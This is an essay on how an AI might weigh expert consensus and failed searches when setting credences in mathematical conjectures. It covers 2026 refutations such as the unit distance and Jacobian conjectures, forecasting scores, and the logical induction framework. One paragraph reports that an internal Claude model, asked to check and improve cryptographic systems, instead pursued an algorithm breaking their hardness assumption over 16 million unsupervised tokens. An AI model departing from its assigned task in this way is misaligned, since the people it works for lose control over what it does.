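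A similar limit applies to numerical estimates. If any two experts' errors have correlation ρ, the average of n estimates is as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, a hundred experts are worth about 3.3 independent ones, and a million are worth hardly any more. Language models learn from papers the experts wrote, so a model's agreement with them may add little evidence too.

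### What experts know and have not published

Experts can add information when they know of attempts that are missing from the literature. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams presented an algorithm that refuted two central hypotheses in their field, in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. They mention in a footnote that they had earlier tried similar approaches without success. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine commentators on the unit distance problem, had briefly tried and failed to build a counterexample.

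*An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) describes work Senger did mostly between 2015 and 2021, when he got stuck. He made it public only after the refutation had revived interest in the problem. A poll that asks experts only whether they believe the conjecture would miss attempts like this. An AI that asked what they had tried, and for how long, would learn about such attempts and could improve its estimates of a and b.

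### Polls and forecasts

William Gasarch has polled computer scientists about P versus NP three times. The published results seem to show rapidly growing confidence that P ≠ NP.

| Poll | P ≠ NP | P = NP | Share for P ≠ NP among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 61% | 9% | 87% |
| 2012 | 83% | 9% | 90% |
| 2019 | 88% | 12% | 88% |

In the first two polls, the remaining respondents had no opinion or gave another answer, such as that the question is undecidable. Among those who chose a side, the split hardly changed in 17 years. An 88% vote for P ≠ NP also doesn't mean that the average credence was 0.88. Ryan Williams, whose credence is 0.8, and Scott Aaronson, whose credence is near 0.99, each count as one vote for P ≠ NP. The poll would be unanimous even if everyone had a credence of only 0.6.

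Gasarch also reported that 99% of the respondents he regarded as experts chose P ≠ NP in 2019. They know the arguments best, but they are also the most likely to rely on the same ones.

In *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, his answers to the second poll, Aaronson compared his confidence in P ≠ NP to his confidence that a giant marmoset from Venus would not eat him the next day. A commenter called Anup asked whether people's failure to find a fast algorithm was evidence at all. Anup wrote that nobody would be impressed if third graders had tried and failed, and asked why adults are different. The answer is that b depends on the searchers' ability, and nobody knows how able a searcher has to be. Aaronson instead argued that P ≠ NP explains a great deal, and that anyone who accepts P = NP must still believe that most other pairs of complexity classes differ. An AI can assess those arguments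 without counting how many people accept them.

A forecast is more useful than a vote because someone can score it later. In the same discussion, Aaronson offered odds of 2 to 1 that theorists could remove a small extra factor from the running time of the fastest known method for multiplying n-digit numbers. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven removed it in 2019, at least for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Aaronson's credence of 0.67 gives a squared-error score of 0.11, where lower is better.

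Williams published a list of estimated likelihoods in 2018, but warned that the figures were not rigorous and that their order mattered more. He gave 70% to the exponential-time hypothesis and 25% to a stronger version, which states roughly that when clauses can be of any length, no algorithm for satisfiability is much faster than trying all 2^n assignments. OpenAI's refutation of the weaker hypothesis in October 2026 also refuted the stronger version, because the stronger version implies the weaker one.

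| Claim | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication without the extra factor | Aaronson, 0.67 | True | 0.11 |
| Exponential-time hypothesis | Williams, 0.70 | False | 0.49 |
| Strong exponential-time hypothesis | Williams, 0.25 | False | 0.06 |

A forecaster who always answered 0.5 would score 0.25 on each hypothesis. Williams did worse than this on one and much better on the other. The same discovery settled both hypotheses, so the two results are closer to one test of his judgement than two.

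Williams's forecast for the strong hypothesis is still notable because he disagreed with most of his colleagues. In his talk slides, *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, he says he believes the hypothesis is false and that this is a minority opinion. He lists several failed attempts to refute it, some of which led him to other theorems, including a circuit lower bound that had been a notorious open problem. He had spent years on the side of the question that most of his colleagues neglected, so his opinion was more independent than another majority opinion would have been.

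### The unit distance conjecture

Erdős's arrangement was a square grid. If the spacing is chosen well, a grid of n points has about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs at distance one, for some fixed c. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that this must happen for every arrangement. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved that the number of pairs is at most a constant times n^(4/3), and nobody has improved that exponent. By 1995 Erdős was offering $500 for either a proof or a disproof.

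The points of the grid correspond to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. A natural way to look for a better arrangement is to choose another number system of this kind and take more and more of its points. Will Sawin, who also contributed to the paper by Alon and colleagues, shows that every such system gives essentially Erdős's bound, so someone who tried a few would have seen no sign that the choice mattered.

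OpenAI's model instead kept the size of the region fixed and used an infinite sequence of number systems of increasing degree, a measure of their complexity. Tsimerman had considered raising the degree in his own attempt, but he found the idea daunting and says such approaches often don't work out. The proof's tools came from existing number theory, and the simplified version takes only a few pages.

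In that simplified version, the exponent exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10^-38. At that rate, the guaranteed number of pairs reaches twice the number of points only when n has about 5 × 10^36 digits. Experiments with small sets of points could hardly have suggested the construction. Sawin has since raised the exponent to 1.014114, according to Senger.

Bloom says that to find the counterexample, a mathematician had to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove it, believe that other number systems were worth exploring, and know the relevant theory. Suppose each mathematician who spent enough time on the problem had a 0.1 chance of meeting each of the other three conditions, independently. The chance of meeting all three would be 0.001. If a hundred such people worked on the problem, b would be 0.095, and their failure to find a counterexample would raise a credence of 0.5 to about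 0.52.

Melanie Matchett Wood thinks a group with the nine commentators' expertise would have found a counterexample if it had spent about as long looking for one as the commentators spent studying OpenAI's. She adds that nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group. Arul Shankar notes that the model spent most of its recorded reasoning trying to build a counterexample.

When a widely shared belief fails, beliefs that depend on the same reasoning become doubtful too. Quanta Magazine reports that four mathematicians, including Bloom, soon used related techniques to refute the real-number version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture, which concerns how slowly a set's sums and products can both grow. The whole-number version is still open.

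### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that move points according to polynomial formulas. A map's *Jacobian determinant* measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is a constant other than zero, the map doesn't fold or crush space near any point. The conjecture states that another polynomial map then sends every point back to where it started. Ludwig Kraus proposed a version in 1884, Ott-Heinrich Keller gave it its current form in 1939, and Stephen Smale included it in his 1998 list of problems for the next century, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026).

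On 19 July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with Claude Fable 5. The map sends (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates, as given in *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026):

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere. But the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can check this with a page of arithmetic. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verified it with the proof checker Isabelle. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. The two-dimensional conjecture remains open.

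A short counterexample can still be hard to find. The three formulas have 16 terms in total when multiplied out. Polynomials of the same degrees (7, 6 and 4) could have up to 239 terms, and there are about 3 × 10^24 ways to choose 16 of them, even before choosing the coefficients. A blind search would have had almost no chance of finding the counterexample, so b for such a search was close to zero.

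Expert opinion is harder to establish here than for the unit distance conjecture. Some results were encouraging. Stuart Wang proved the conjecture for polynomials of degree two in 1980, and T. T. Moh checked the two-dimensional case up to degree 100 in 1983. But Sergey Pinchuk showed in 1994 that a similar claim fails for real numbers if the determinant is only required never to be zero. Arno van den Essen, who wrote a standard book on the subject, published a 1997 article titled *To Believe or Not to Believe*. Without a poll or a good record of how mathematicians divided their effort, calling the refutation the failure of a firm consensus would be too strong.

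Gao (2026) reports in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* that David Speyer explained the map within days by showing that it sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve. A point away from a curve often lies on several of its tangent lines, so the map can reach the same point more than once. Van den Essen (2026) gives another way to find such a map in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

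The refutation should also lower an AI's credence in the two-dimensional conjecture, since it is no longer plausible that a constant determinant prevents this kind of failure in general. The drop should be limited, because Gao's construction works only above two dimensions and Moh's result still stands.

### The 3SUM and shortest paths hypotheses

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. The textbook algorithms take about n² and n³ steps, respectively. For decades nobody had lowered either exponent, although theorists had found smaller savings. The 3SUM and shortest paths hypotheses state that no algorithm can lower them.

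Many theorists relied on these hypotheses in *fine-grained complexity*, a field that studies the exact exponents of running times. They proved reductions, which are theorems showing that a faster algorithm for one problem would give a faster algorithm for another. A group of problems turned out to be equivalent to shortest paths, so either all of them had an algorithm with an exponent below 3 or none did. Each failure to speed up one of them therefore seemed to support the hypothesis. But people had attacked all these problems with much the same techniques, so the failures were far from independent.

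Both problems also reduce to one about triangles in networks. Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that many had come to regard the triangle problem as one of the most reliably hard in the field. Fast methods for multiplying matrices seemed to help only when an algorithm needed most of the entries in the result, and here it needs relatively few. The new algorithm uses a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, based on a 1981 identity of Arnold Schönhage's, but skips the steps that contribute only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried and failed with a different, later set of identities.

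Researchers had mostly used the reductions as evidence that problems were hard, but the same reductions now turned one fast algorithm into fast algorithms for dozens of problems. The exponents fell to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for shortest paths. For a trillion numbers, the change in the 3SUM exponent alone would cut the running time by about 2%, and the algorithm's hidden constants are enormous, so nobody could have discovered the speedup by timing programs.

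An Anthropic employee had asked an internal Claude model to check and improve some cryptographic systems whose security depends on a related problem being hard. The model instead found an algorithm for the problem, in a session that produced 16 million tokens without human input. Theorists had put much of their effort into deriving consequences from the hypotheses, whereas the model attacked the assumption itself.

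A plausible explanation of why a problem is hard may rest on little more than the failure to solve it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams could not extend their result to k-SUM, the problem of deciding whether k numbers add up to zero, for k of 4 or more. They thought one good reason for the lack of progress was that nobody knew how to reduce the problem to smaller versions of itself. Soon afterwards, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) refuted the k-SUM hypothesis for odd k and gave an algorithm for 3SUM that fits in about five pages and needs no matrix multiplication.

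The October paper also explains why satisfiability might be harder than 3SUM. Theorists already knew of unusually fast algorithms for 3SUM in more powerful models of computation, but of nothing comparable for satisfiability. In hindsight, those algorithms were a reasonable warning about 3SUM. But there was no such warning about the strong exponential-time hypothesis, which was refuted the same month.

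### Earlier reversals

In 1957, Warren Hirsch made a conjecture about polytopes, the higher-dimensional counterparts of polygons and polyhedra. He proposed that on a d-dimensional polytope with n flat faces, one can get from any corner to any other along at most n − d edges. The conjecture holds in up to three dimensions, but Victor Klee and David Walkup showed in 1967 that it fails for shapes that extend to infinity.

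Francisco Santos refuted the Hirsch conjecture for ordinary polytopes in 2010. His counterexample has 43 dimensions and 86 faces, and two of its corners are at least 44 edges apart, while the conjecture allows at most 43. Checking every polytope in a few dimensions would not have found it. Santos built it from a five-dimensional polytope with a special property. He has recalled that Klee asked him in 2003 why he didn't try to disprove the conjecture.

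In 1966, Stephen Hedetniemi made a conjecture about how many colours it takes to colour the points of a network so that linked points always differ. The product of two networks has a point for every pair made of one point from each network. Two pairs are linked if their first points are linked and their second points are linked. A colouring of either network also gives a colouring of the product, so the product never needs more colours than the network that needs fewer. Hedetniemi conjectured that the product always needs exactly that many.

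Mohamed El-Zahar and Norbert Sauer proved in 1985 that if two networks each need at least four colours, their product does too. But nobody had shown that the product must need at least five, however many colours the original networks need, so only a very small part of the conjecture had been proven. Yaroslav Shitov refuted it in 2019 with a three-page paper. The first counterexamples were astronomically large, but later ones have only thousands of points.

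Quanta Magazine's *The Year in Computer Science* (2025) describes two more surprises. Andrew Krapivin, an undergraduate, overturned a 40-year-old conjecture while working on hash tables, a common way to store data. He had not heard of the conjecture, so it did not discourage him. Williams found that algorithms need far less memory than researchers had long assumed.

### Beliefs that were confirmed

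Other expert beliefs turned out to be correct. The Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP are both true, and so is the *cycle double cover conjecture* from the 1970s. It states that every network that stays connected when any single link breaks has a collection of loops that uses every link exactly twice. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a Lean version of the proof that runs to 5,713 lines and relies on a few earlier results.

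The similar number of these successes and the reversals of 2026 doesn't show that experts are right about half the time, because both groups consist of famous cases and leave out the many beliefs that nobody has yet been able to test.

The cases suggest that some kinds of agreement deserve more trust than others. The unit distance conjecture and the hypotheses about 3SUM, shortest paths and satisfiability were all claims that nobody could do much better than the best known arrangement or algorithm. The evidence for such claims is mostly that people have tried and failed to do better. Before its proof, the Riemann hypothesis also had support from the versions that Weil and others had proved. VP ≠ VNP is an exception, since it is also a claim that no fast method exists, and it is true.

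### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Institute's prize problems is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a *singularity*, such as a point where the speed becomes infinite. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that such a flow can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 AI agents had worked on the result.

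Two facts count against adding this to the list of reversals. The first is that OpenAI's example involves a smooth external force acting on the fluid. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) gives a more accessible account, in which the fluid's maximum speed grows without limit as time approaches 1. The official problem accepts a solution of this kind. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* identifies the result with statements C and D of the problem, which allow a force. Statements A and B concern a fluid with no external force, so September's proof does not contradict the belief that unforced flows stay smooth.

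Second, experts don't seem to have agreed beforehand that singularities were impossible. Tao had shown in 2014 that a modified version of the equations can produce one, and he suggested that the real equations might behave similarly. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already produced singularities with rougher forces. *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations* (Howlett, June 2026) described people and AI systems competing to find a singularity. So the search for one was well under way, unlike the search for a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture. Counting the result as a reversal would require a poll or a set of dated statements in which most experts predicted the opposite.

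### Why reversals are easy to remember

A refuted consensus makes a better story than a confirmed one, and refutations may also arrive sooner than proofs. Gowers misheard the news about the unit distance conjecture and thought OpenAI had proved it. He was relieved to learn it had been disproved, because he could imagine a model finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea.

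Suppose mathematicians widely believe 100 conjectures, of which 90 are true. AI systems then refute five of the ten false ones and prove nine of the 90 true ones. Refutations make up 5 of the 14 settled cases, or 36%, although the experts were wrong about only 10% of the conjectures. If people remember four of the refutations and three of the proofs, 57% of the cases they remember will be refutations.

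An AI can avoid this distortion by listing widely held beliefs before anyone settles them, with the date and the evidence for the agreement on each. It should keep the unsettled ones on the list, because the true error rate depends on them too. Williams's list is a start, but the refutation of two related hypotheses is far too little evidence to estimate how reliable experts are.

### Should mathematicians try as hard to refute as to prove?

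In a 2020 essay called *What if they are all wrong?*, Igor Pak, a combinatorialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, questions mathematicians' faith in conjectures and argues that they should work as hard to refute conjectures as to prove them. With the unit distance conjecture, for example, people put more effort into looking for a proof, which did not exist, than into looking for a counterexample. The resulting lack of counterexamples made the conjecture look more likely to be true than it was.

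Daniel Litt, another of the nine commentators, gives two reasons why a fairly short solution might go unnoticed. People working on a problem may settle too early on an approach or a belief about the answer, or the solution may need ideas from a field they don't know. More attempts at refutation would help with the first but not necessarily the second.

One reply is that proofs usually teach mathematicians more than counterexamples do. Bloom says some specialists may be disappointed by how little the unit distance refutation reveals about geometry, since a proof would probably have required powerful new tools. The Columbia mathematician Andrew Blumberg similarly told Mashable that the Jacobian counterexample mostly shows there are "a lot of polynomials", Smithsonian Magazine reports. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, said it "would be nice to be able to tell a story" about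 why the counterexample works (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*).

These replies concern what mathematicians want from their work. They matter less to an AI setting a credence, which needs to know the answer even if it isn't illuminating. A refutation can also lead to further results. The 3SUM algorithm made dozens of other problems easier, and Speyer's explanation of the Jacobian map led to families of counterexamples.

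A better objection is that dividing effort equally is rarely best. Blackwell's rule for searching the seabed also applies here, so each step should go to the search with the highest chance of success per unit of effort. Suppose an AI has a credence of 0.9 in a conjecture. A month spent looking for a proof has a 0.01 chance of finding one if the conjecture is true, and a month spent looking for a counterexample has a 0.2 chance of finding one if it is false. The overall chances are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for a proof and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for a counterexample, so the AI should start by looking for a counterexample, even though it thinks the conjecture is very probably true.

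Each month that the search fails to find a counterexample multiplies the odds on the conjecture by 1/0.8 = 1.25. After four months the credence is 0.956, and trying to prove the conjecture becomes the better choice. Failed attempts at a proof then slowly lower the credence, so the AI should return to looking for a counterexample about one month in every 23. With these figures, a mathematician who followed Pak's equal division would spend too much time on refutation in the long run, but one who never tried refutation would miss the most promising months of work.

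## Keeping many credences consistent: logical induction

An AI that works on many conjectures at once also has to keep its credences consistent. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. The twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2, implies this result. Suppose that before Zhang's proof an AI gave the twin prime conjecture a credence of 0.9 and the weaker claim 0.8. An opponent could sell the AI a ticket that pays a dollar if the conjecture is true, for 90 cents, and buy a similar ticket on the weaker claim from it for 80 cents. If the conjecture is true, so is the weaker claim, and the two payouts cancel out. If the conjecture is false, the opponent owes nothing. Either way, the AI loses at least 10 cents.

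The AI can fix this pair as soon as it notices the implication, but it may hold credences in thousands of claims without having worked out how they are related. Noticing a relation also doesn't determine how far a credence should move. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) recall being tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture after Zhang's proof, and ask by how much. Their theory describes good credences for a reasoner still discovering such relations.

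### Earlier probabilities for mathematical statements

Haim Gaifman worked out in 1964 what fully consistent credences would be. A *model* of some axioms is a structure in which all of them hold, and the axioms of arithmetic have many models besides the ordinary whole numbers. Credences are consistent exactly when there is a single probability distribution over models such that each credence equals the chance that its statement holds in a model drawn from it. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) explains that such credences can express doubt about which model is the true system of numbers, but not about a far digit of π. The digit's value is provable, and a provable statement holds in every model, so its credence is 1 even if nobody has found the proof.

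Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that a reasoner should also have a credence in each implication, so that discovering that one holds counts as evidence. Corfield gives an example in a comment on Yuan's essay. Someone is 50% sure of a formula for the curved surface area of a truncated cone, then learns that with the height set to zero it gives the right area for a flat ring. They already knew the ring's area, but not that the formula would yield it. If the probability that the formula is wrong and still passes this test is 0.1, the credence rises to 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. Garber's scheme allows this update, but it assumes that the reasoner knows every consequence of propositional logic, and it does not determine what credence an undiscovered implication should have.

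In 2013 Marcus Hutter and co-authors defined credences that are consistent and that approach 1 for a general claim as more of its cases are confirmed. No program can compute these credences or even converge to them. A year earlier, Abram Demski had found a computable method whose credences become consistent as computing time grows without limit. Consistency in the limit is a weak requirement, because a method can meet it while giving probability 1 to both "this program outputs 0" and "this program outputs 1", as long as it corrects them once the program has finished.

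Computability alone is an even weaker requirement. Arbital's *Logical Induction (incomplete)* points out that a program could search through all proofs and assign probability 1 to whatever it has proved, 0 to whatever it has disproved, and ½ to everything else. It would assign a probability to every statement but be useless, because a good method has to give sensible credences before it finds a proof.

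### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues start with a program that keeps producing theorems. By day n, for example, it might have listed every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every statement, and these prices are its credences. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner must buy or sell shares at its own prices.

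The reasoner's opponents are *traders*. A trader is a program that takes the day's number and the history of prices, and outputs how many shares of each statement to buy or sell. It must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day n is at most some fixed power of n. A sequence of prices satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, and is called a *logical inductor*, if no efficient trader can gain without limit while risking only a bounded sum.

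Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the statement is proved on day 11, the trader has risked only $5 before the proof. After 1,000 days it has spent $500 on shares worth $1,000, and its gains keep growing, so these prices violate the logical induction criterion.

Shares are harder to value while their statements remain unsettled, so the criterion values them in *worlds*. A world labels every statement true or false, respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not", and makes every theorem listed so far true. A trader's risk is the most it could lose in any of these worlds, and its gain is unlimited if the value of its holdings in them can rise above any figure.

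A trader can therefore profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose it buys ten shares of one statement at 20 cents and ten of another at 30 cents, for $5 in total. If a theorem then shows that at least one of the two is true, the holdings are worth at least $10 in every remaining world. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid out only on proofs would be pricing whether a statement is provable. For an undecidable statement, shares in the statement and in its negation would both be worthless, although exactly one of the two is true. If shares are instead valued by what they are worth in each remaining world, the two prices can still add up to 1.

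### A wrong price for far digits of π

Let the claim for day n be that the digit of π at decimal place 2^n is 7. The claim is easy to write down, but no known method finds the digit in much fewer than 2^n steps. Suppose that a tenth of these digits are 7s and that no efficient program can pick out a group of them with a different proportion. Suppose also that the reasoner prices each day's claim at 15 cents on day n.

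A trader can exploit this without computing any digits. It sells one share and waits until the stream of theorems settles that digit before selling the next, so it never has more than 85 cents at stake. Over 1,000 bets it receives $150 and pays out about $100, for a gain of about $50. An early run of 7s can cause losses, but these are limited because the proportion of 7s approaches a tenth. The trader's gains grow without limit, so a logical inductor cannot keep the price at 15 cents.

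A price of 12 cents would fail in the same way, because a trader could gain an average of 2 cents a bet, so the price has to approach 10 cents. If someone later found a fast way to compute these digits, some trader would use it, and the prices would have to approach $0 or $1.

The correction in this example can also be slow. If the trader first bets on day 10, it bets on the digit at place 1,024, which the theorems might settle around day 1,024. Its next bet is then on the digit at place 2^1,024, so its third might have to wait until around day 2^1,024, a number with 309 digits. A trader with a bigger budget could keep more bets open, but it would eventually have to wait too.

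### How the algorithm defeats every trader

Garrabrant and colleagues stated the criterion and gave an algorithm that meets it for any computable stream of theorems. The algorithm's main idea is to find prices at which traders would not trade.

A single trader might buy 0.8 − p shares of a statement when its price is p, and sell when this number is negative. At a price of 0.8, it would make no trade. If a trader buys at every price, the algorithm sets the price at $1, where buying cannot make a profit. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist for many statements at once if each trader's orders change continuously with the prices.

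Without continuity, some statements would have no workable price. One example is a statement that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. A trader that bought a full share whenever the price was below 50 cents, and sold one otherwise, would profit at any price. A continuous trader has to shrink its orders as the price nears 50 cents. The algorithm's prices for such statements approach 50 cents.

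The algorithm handles all efficient traders together by listing them and adding one to a combined "trading firm" each day. It gives each trader a budget and stops the trader once its losses could reach that budget. It also roughly halves the size of orders with each step down the list. Suppose the trader above, which buys 0.8 − p shares, has weight 1/2, and another with weight 1/4 buys 0.2 − p shares. Their combined order is zero when 0.5(0.8 − p) + 0.25(0.2 − p) = 0, which gives a price of 0.6. The price is a weighted average of the traders' estimates, and traders that lose their budgets no longer affect it.

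On day n, the algorithm searches for prices at which the firm's trades gain at most 2^-n dollars in any world, so the firm gains less than $1 over all days. If any efficient trader could gain without limit, the firm would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's gains, while the other traders could lose no more than $2 in total. The firm would then gain without limit too, which is impossible because its total gain is less than $1.

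### What follows from the criterion

Most of the proofs describe a trader that would make unlimited profits if a property failed. For example, if a statement's price fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy low, sell high and make at least 20 cents each time. Logical induction rules out such traders, so the price of every statement must converge. The limiting prices are also consistent in Gaifman's sense, which means they obey the laws of probability and are 1 for every theorem and 0 for every statement the axioms refute.

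The theory's main advance over Demski's method is that it can give theorems high credence before they are proved. If an efficient program lists an endless series of theorems, the price of the n-th theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however quickly the proofs lengthen. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas. After enough of them have turned out to be correct, Hardy can trust new ones without waiting for proofs.

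Prices become consistent with relations between statements in the same way. If a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, then for large enough n, the day-n prices of the three possible outputs for input n add up to nearly 1, even if running the program would take far longer than computing those prices.

Among statements that a logical inductor prices near 80 cents, the proportion that are true approaches 80%, provided that this proportion converges. It may not converge if statements come in ever larger groups that are true or false together. A reasoner who rightly gives 50% to each statement in a group of a billion will look badly calibrated when all of them turn out to be true. Conjectures can be linked in this way too. For example, any algorithm fast enough to refute the exponential-time hypothesis also refutes its stronger version.

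Finally, the price of a statement never tends to 0 unless the axioms refute it. If it did, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents, and so on, never spending more than $1 in total. After 20 purchases, its shares would be worth $20 in any world where the statement is true, and the axioms never rule out all such worlds. For the same reason, no price tends to 1 unless the axioms prove the statement.

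### Verified cases and failed searches

This last property implies a surprising answer to Boolos's question about what happens to a credence as verification goes on. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true but Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute it. As the days pass, theorems confirm the conjecture for one even number after another, but a logical inductor's credence in it still converges to some number below 1.

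| Status of Goldbach's conjecture | Limiting price of "no counterexample up to N" | Limiting price of the conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Provable from the axioms | 1 for every N | 1 |
| False | 1 if N is below the first counterexample, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| True but undecidable | 1 for every N | Strictly between 0 and 1 |

The remaining doubt concerns models of arithmetic that contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. If the axioms cannot prove the conjecture, some of these models have a counterexample among the extra numbers, which checking ordinary numbers can never rule out. An AI that means only ordinary whole numbers has no reason to share this doubt. It can argue, as before, that an undecidable conjecture of this form must be true, and let its credence approach 1 as a thorough search keeps finding no counterexample.

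Building this argument into a theory has a drawback. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that if computable credences meet some weak consistency conditions and approach 1 for every true claim of Goldbach's form, they must approach 0 for some true claims of the twin prime conjecture's form. Garrabrant and colleagues chose instead to keep their credences away from unjustified extremes. They prove that the remaining doubt is at least C × 2^-k, where k is the length in bits of a program that writes out the statement and C is a constant that nobody has calculated. The doubt may still be tiny, since 2^-k is about 8 × 10^-31 when k is 100.

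The finite claims in the table may be enough for practical decisions. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, a logical inductor's credence on day n that there is no counterexample below 10^(10^n) approaches 1 as n grows, although nobody could check that many numbers. The same holds for any other computable bound. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a program that tries a new method every day for deriving a contradiction from Peano arithmetic. If the axioms are consistent, the inductor's credence that the next attempt will succeed tends to 0, while its credence that no contradiction exists stays below 1.

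The forum question *How much is known about the “inference rules” of logical induction?* proposes two rules for updating on verified cases, with the Collatz conjecture as its example. The first is that confirming a case should never lower the credence in the general claim. Consistent credences obey this rule by Pólya's pattern, so a logical inductor's limiting prices do too, but its prices on a particular day may not. The second is that the credence should tend to 1 as the confirmed cases come to include every number. A logical inductor breaks this rule whenever the axioms cannot prove the claim.

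Logical induction treats failed searches for a proof the same way as verified cases, as theorems. A finite, though enormous, calculation can settle whether "Goldbach's conjecture has no proof shorter than a million characters" is true, and if it is, the statement will eventually appear among the theorems. The theory also limits how an AI may plan to change its credence after a failed search. In the long run, a logical inductor's credence today equals the average of the credences it expects to have later. Suppose an AI has a credence of 0.5 in a claim, and a month's search has a 0.3 chance of finding a proof if the claim is true and no chance of finding a disproof. There is then a 0.15 chance that the credence will rise to 1 and a 0.85 chance that it will fall to 0.35/0.85, or about 0.41, so the average is still 0.5. An AI that would raise its credence after a success but leave it unchanged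 after a failure would break this rule.

### Why the theory gives no number for today

All these guarantees concern what happens eventually. If you set every price on day 23 to zero, the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because traders can gain only a finite amount from one day of bad prices. The same is true of the first trillion days. Two logical inductors can therefore disagree completely about Goldbach's conjecture on any given day.

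No general rule gives the time to wait, either. Suppose a program could calculate, for any statement and any margin, a day after which the price would be within that margin of 1 if the statement were provable. The price of an unprovable statement converges to something below 1, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. A program could then determine whether any statement is provable by searching for a proof while checking for missed deadlines, but Church and Turing showed that no program can do that.

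The algorithm would also take too long to run. It tries one list of prices after another and checks each list against every combination of truth values for the statements involved. With only 100 statements, there can be 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and say its running time is underspecified because it depends on the order in which the traders and prices are listed.

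A more efficient implementation could not avoid all of this computation. MacFie cites a theorem about bets on satisfiability problems. Unless P = NP, for any efficient program that sets the prices, another efficient program can find trades that gain at least a fixed amount at infinitely many problem sizes. So a program whose prices efficient traders can't exploit probably has to be slower than those traders.

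Logical induction gives even less guidance on how much one failed attempt should count. In the two-sided formula, the answer depends on a and b, but logical induction has no such inputs. How a failure changes the credence depends on which traders react to it and how much weight they have, and that weight depends partly on their places in an arbitrary list.

### The defenders' reply

Corfield raised a related objection to the theory in the discussion under Yuan's essay. He thought one of the most interesting questions was what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a particular conjecture, and the algorithm cannot concentrate on one. He thought much of that belief comes from analogies and connections. He quoted the topologist John Morgan, who recalled that experts had no consensus on the Poincaré conjecture until William Thurston made it part of a much broader conjecture about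 three-dimensional spaces. Evidence for the broader conjecture then persuaded them that both were true, even though that evidence had no direct bearing on Poincaré's.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the theory's creators, replied that a logical inductor will use any analogy that leads to explicit predictions. If the statements in one series tend to be true when their counterparts in another are, and an efficient program can list both, a trader will exploit prices that don't reflect the link. More generally, if mathematicians have a procedure for making good guesses, presumably an efficient trader can follow it, and the prices must become at least as accurate as those guesses. Mike Shulman, another commenter, doubted that many real analogies can be written as two matching series of statements. Yuan added that the theory is about how an ideal reasoner with limited computing power ought to think,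 and that how mathematicians actually use analogies is more a matter for cognitive science.

Benson-Tilsen's argument is sound for an infinite sequence of claims, but it doesn't extend to Corfield's question about a single conjecture on a given date. ARC's heuristic estimators are more relevant to that question because they would take arguments about one statement and return a number for it.

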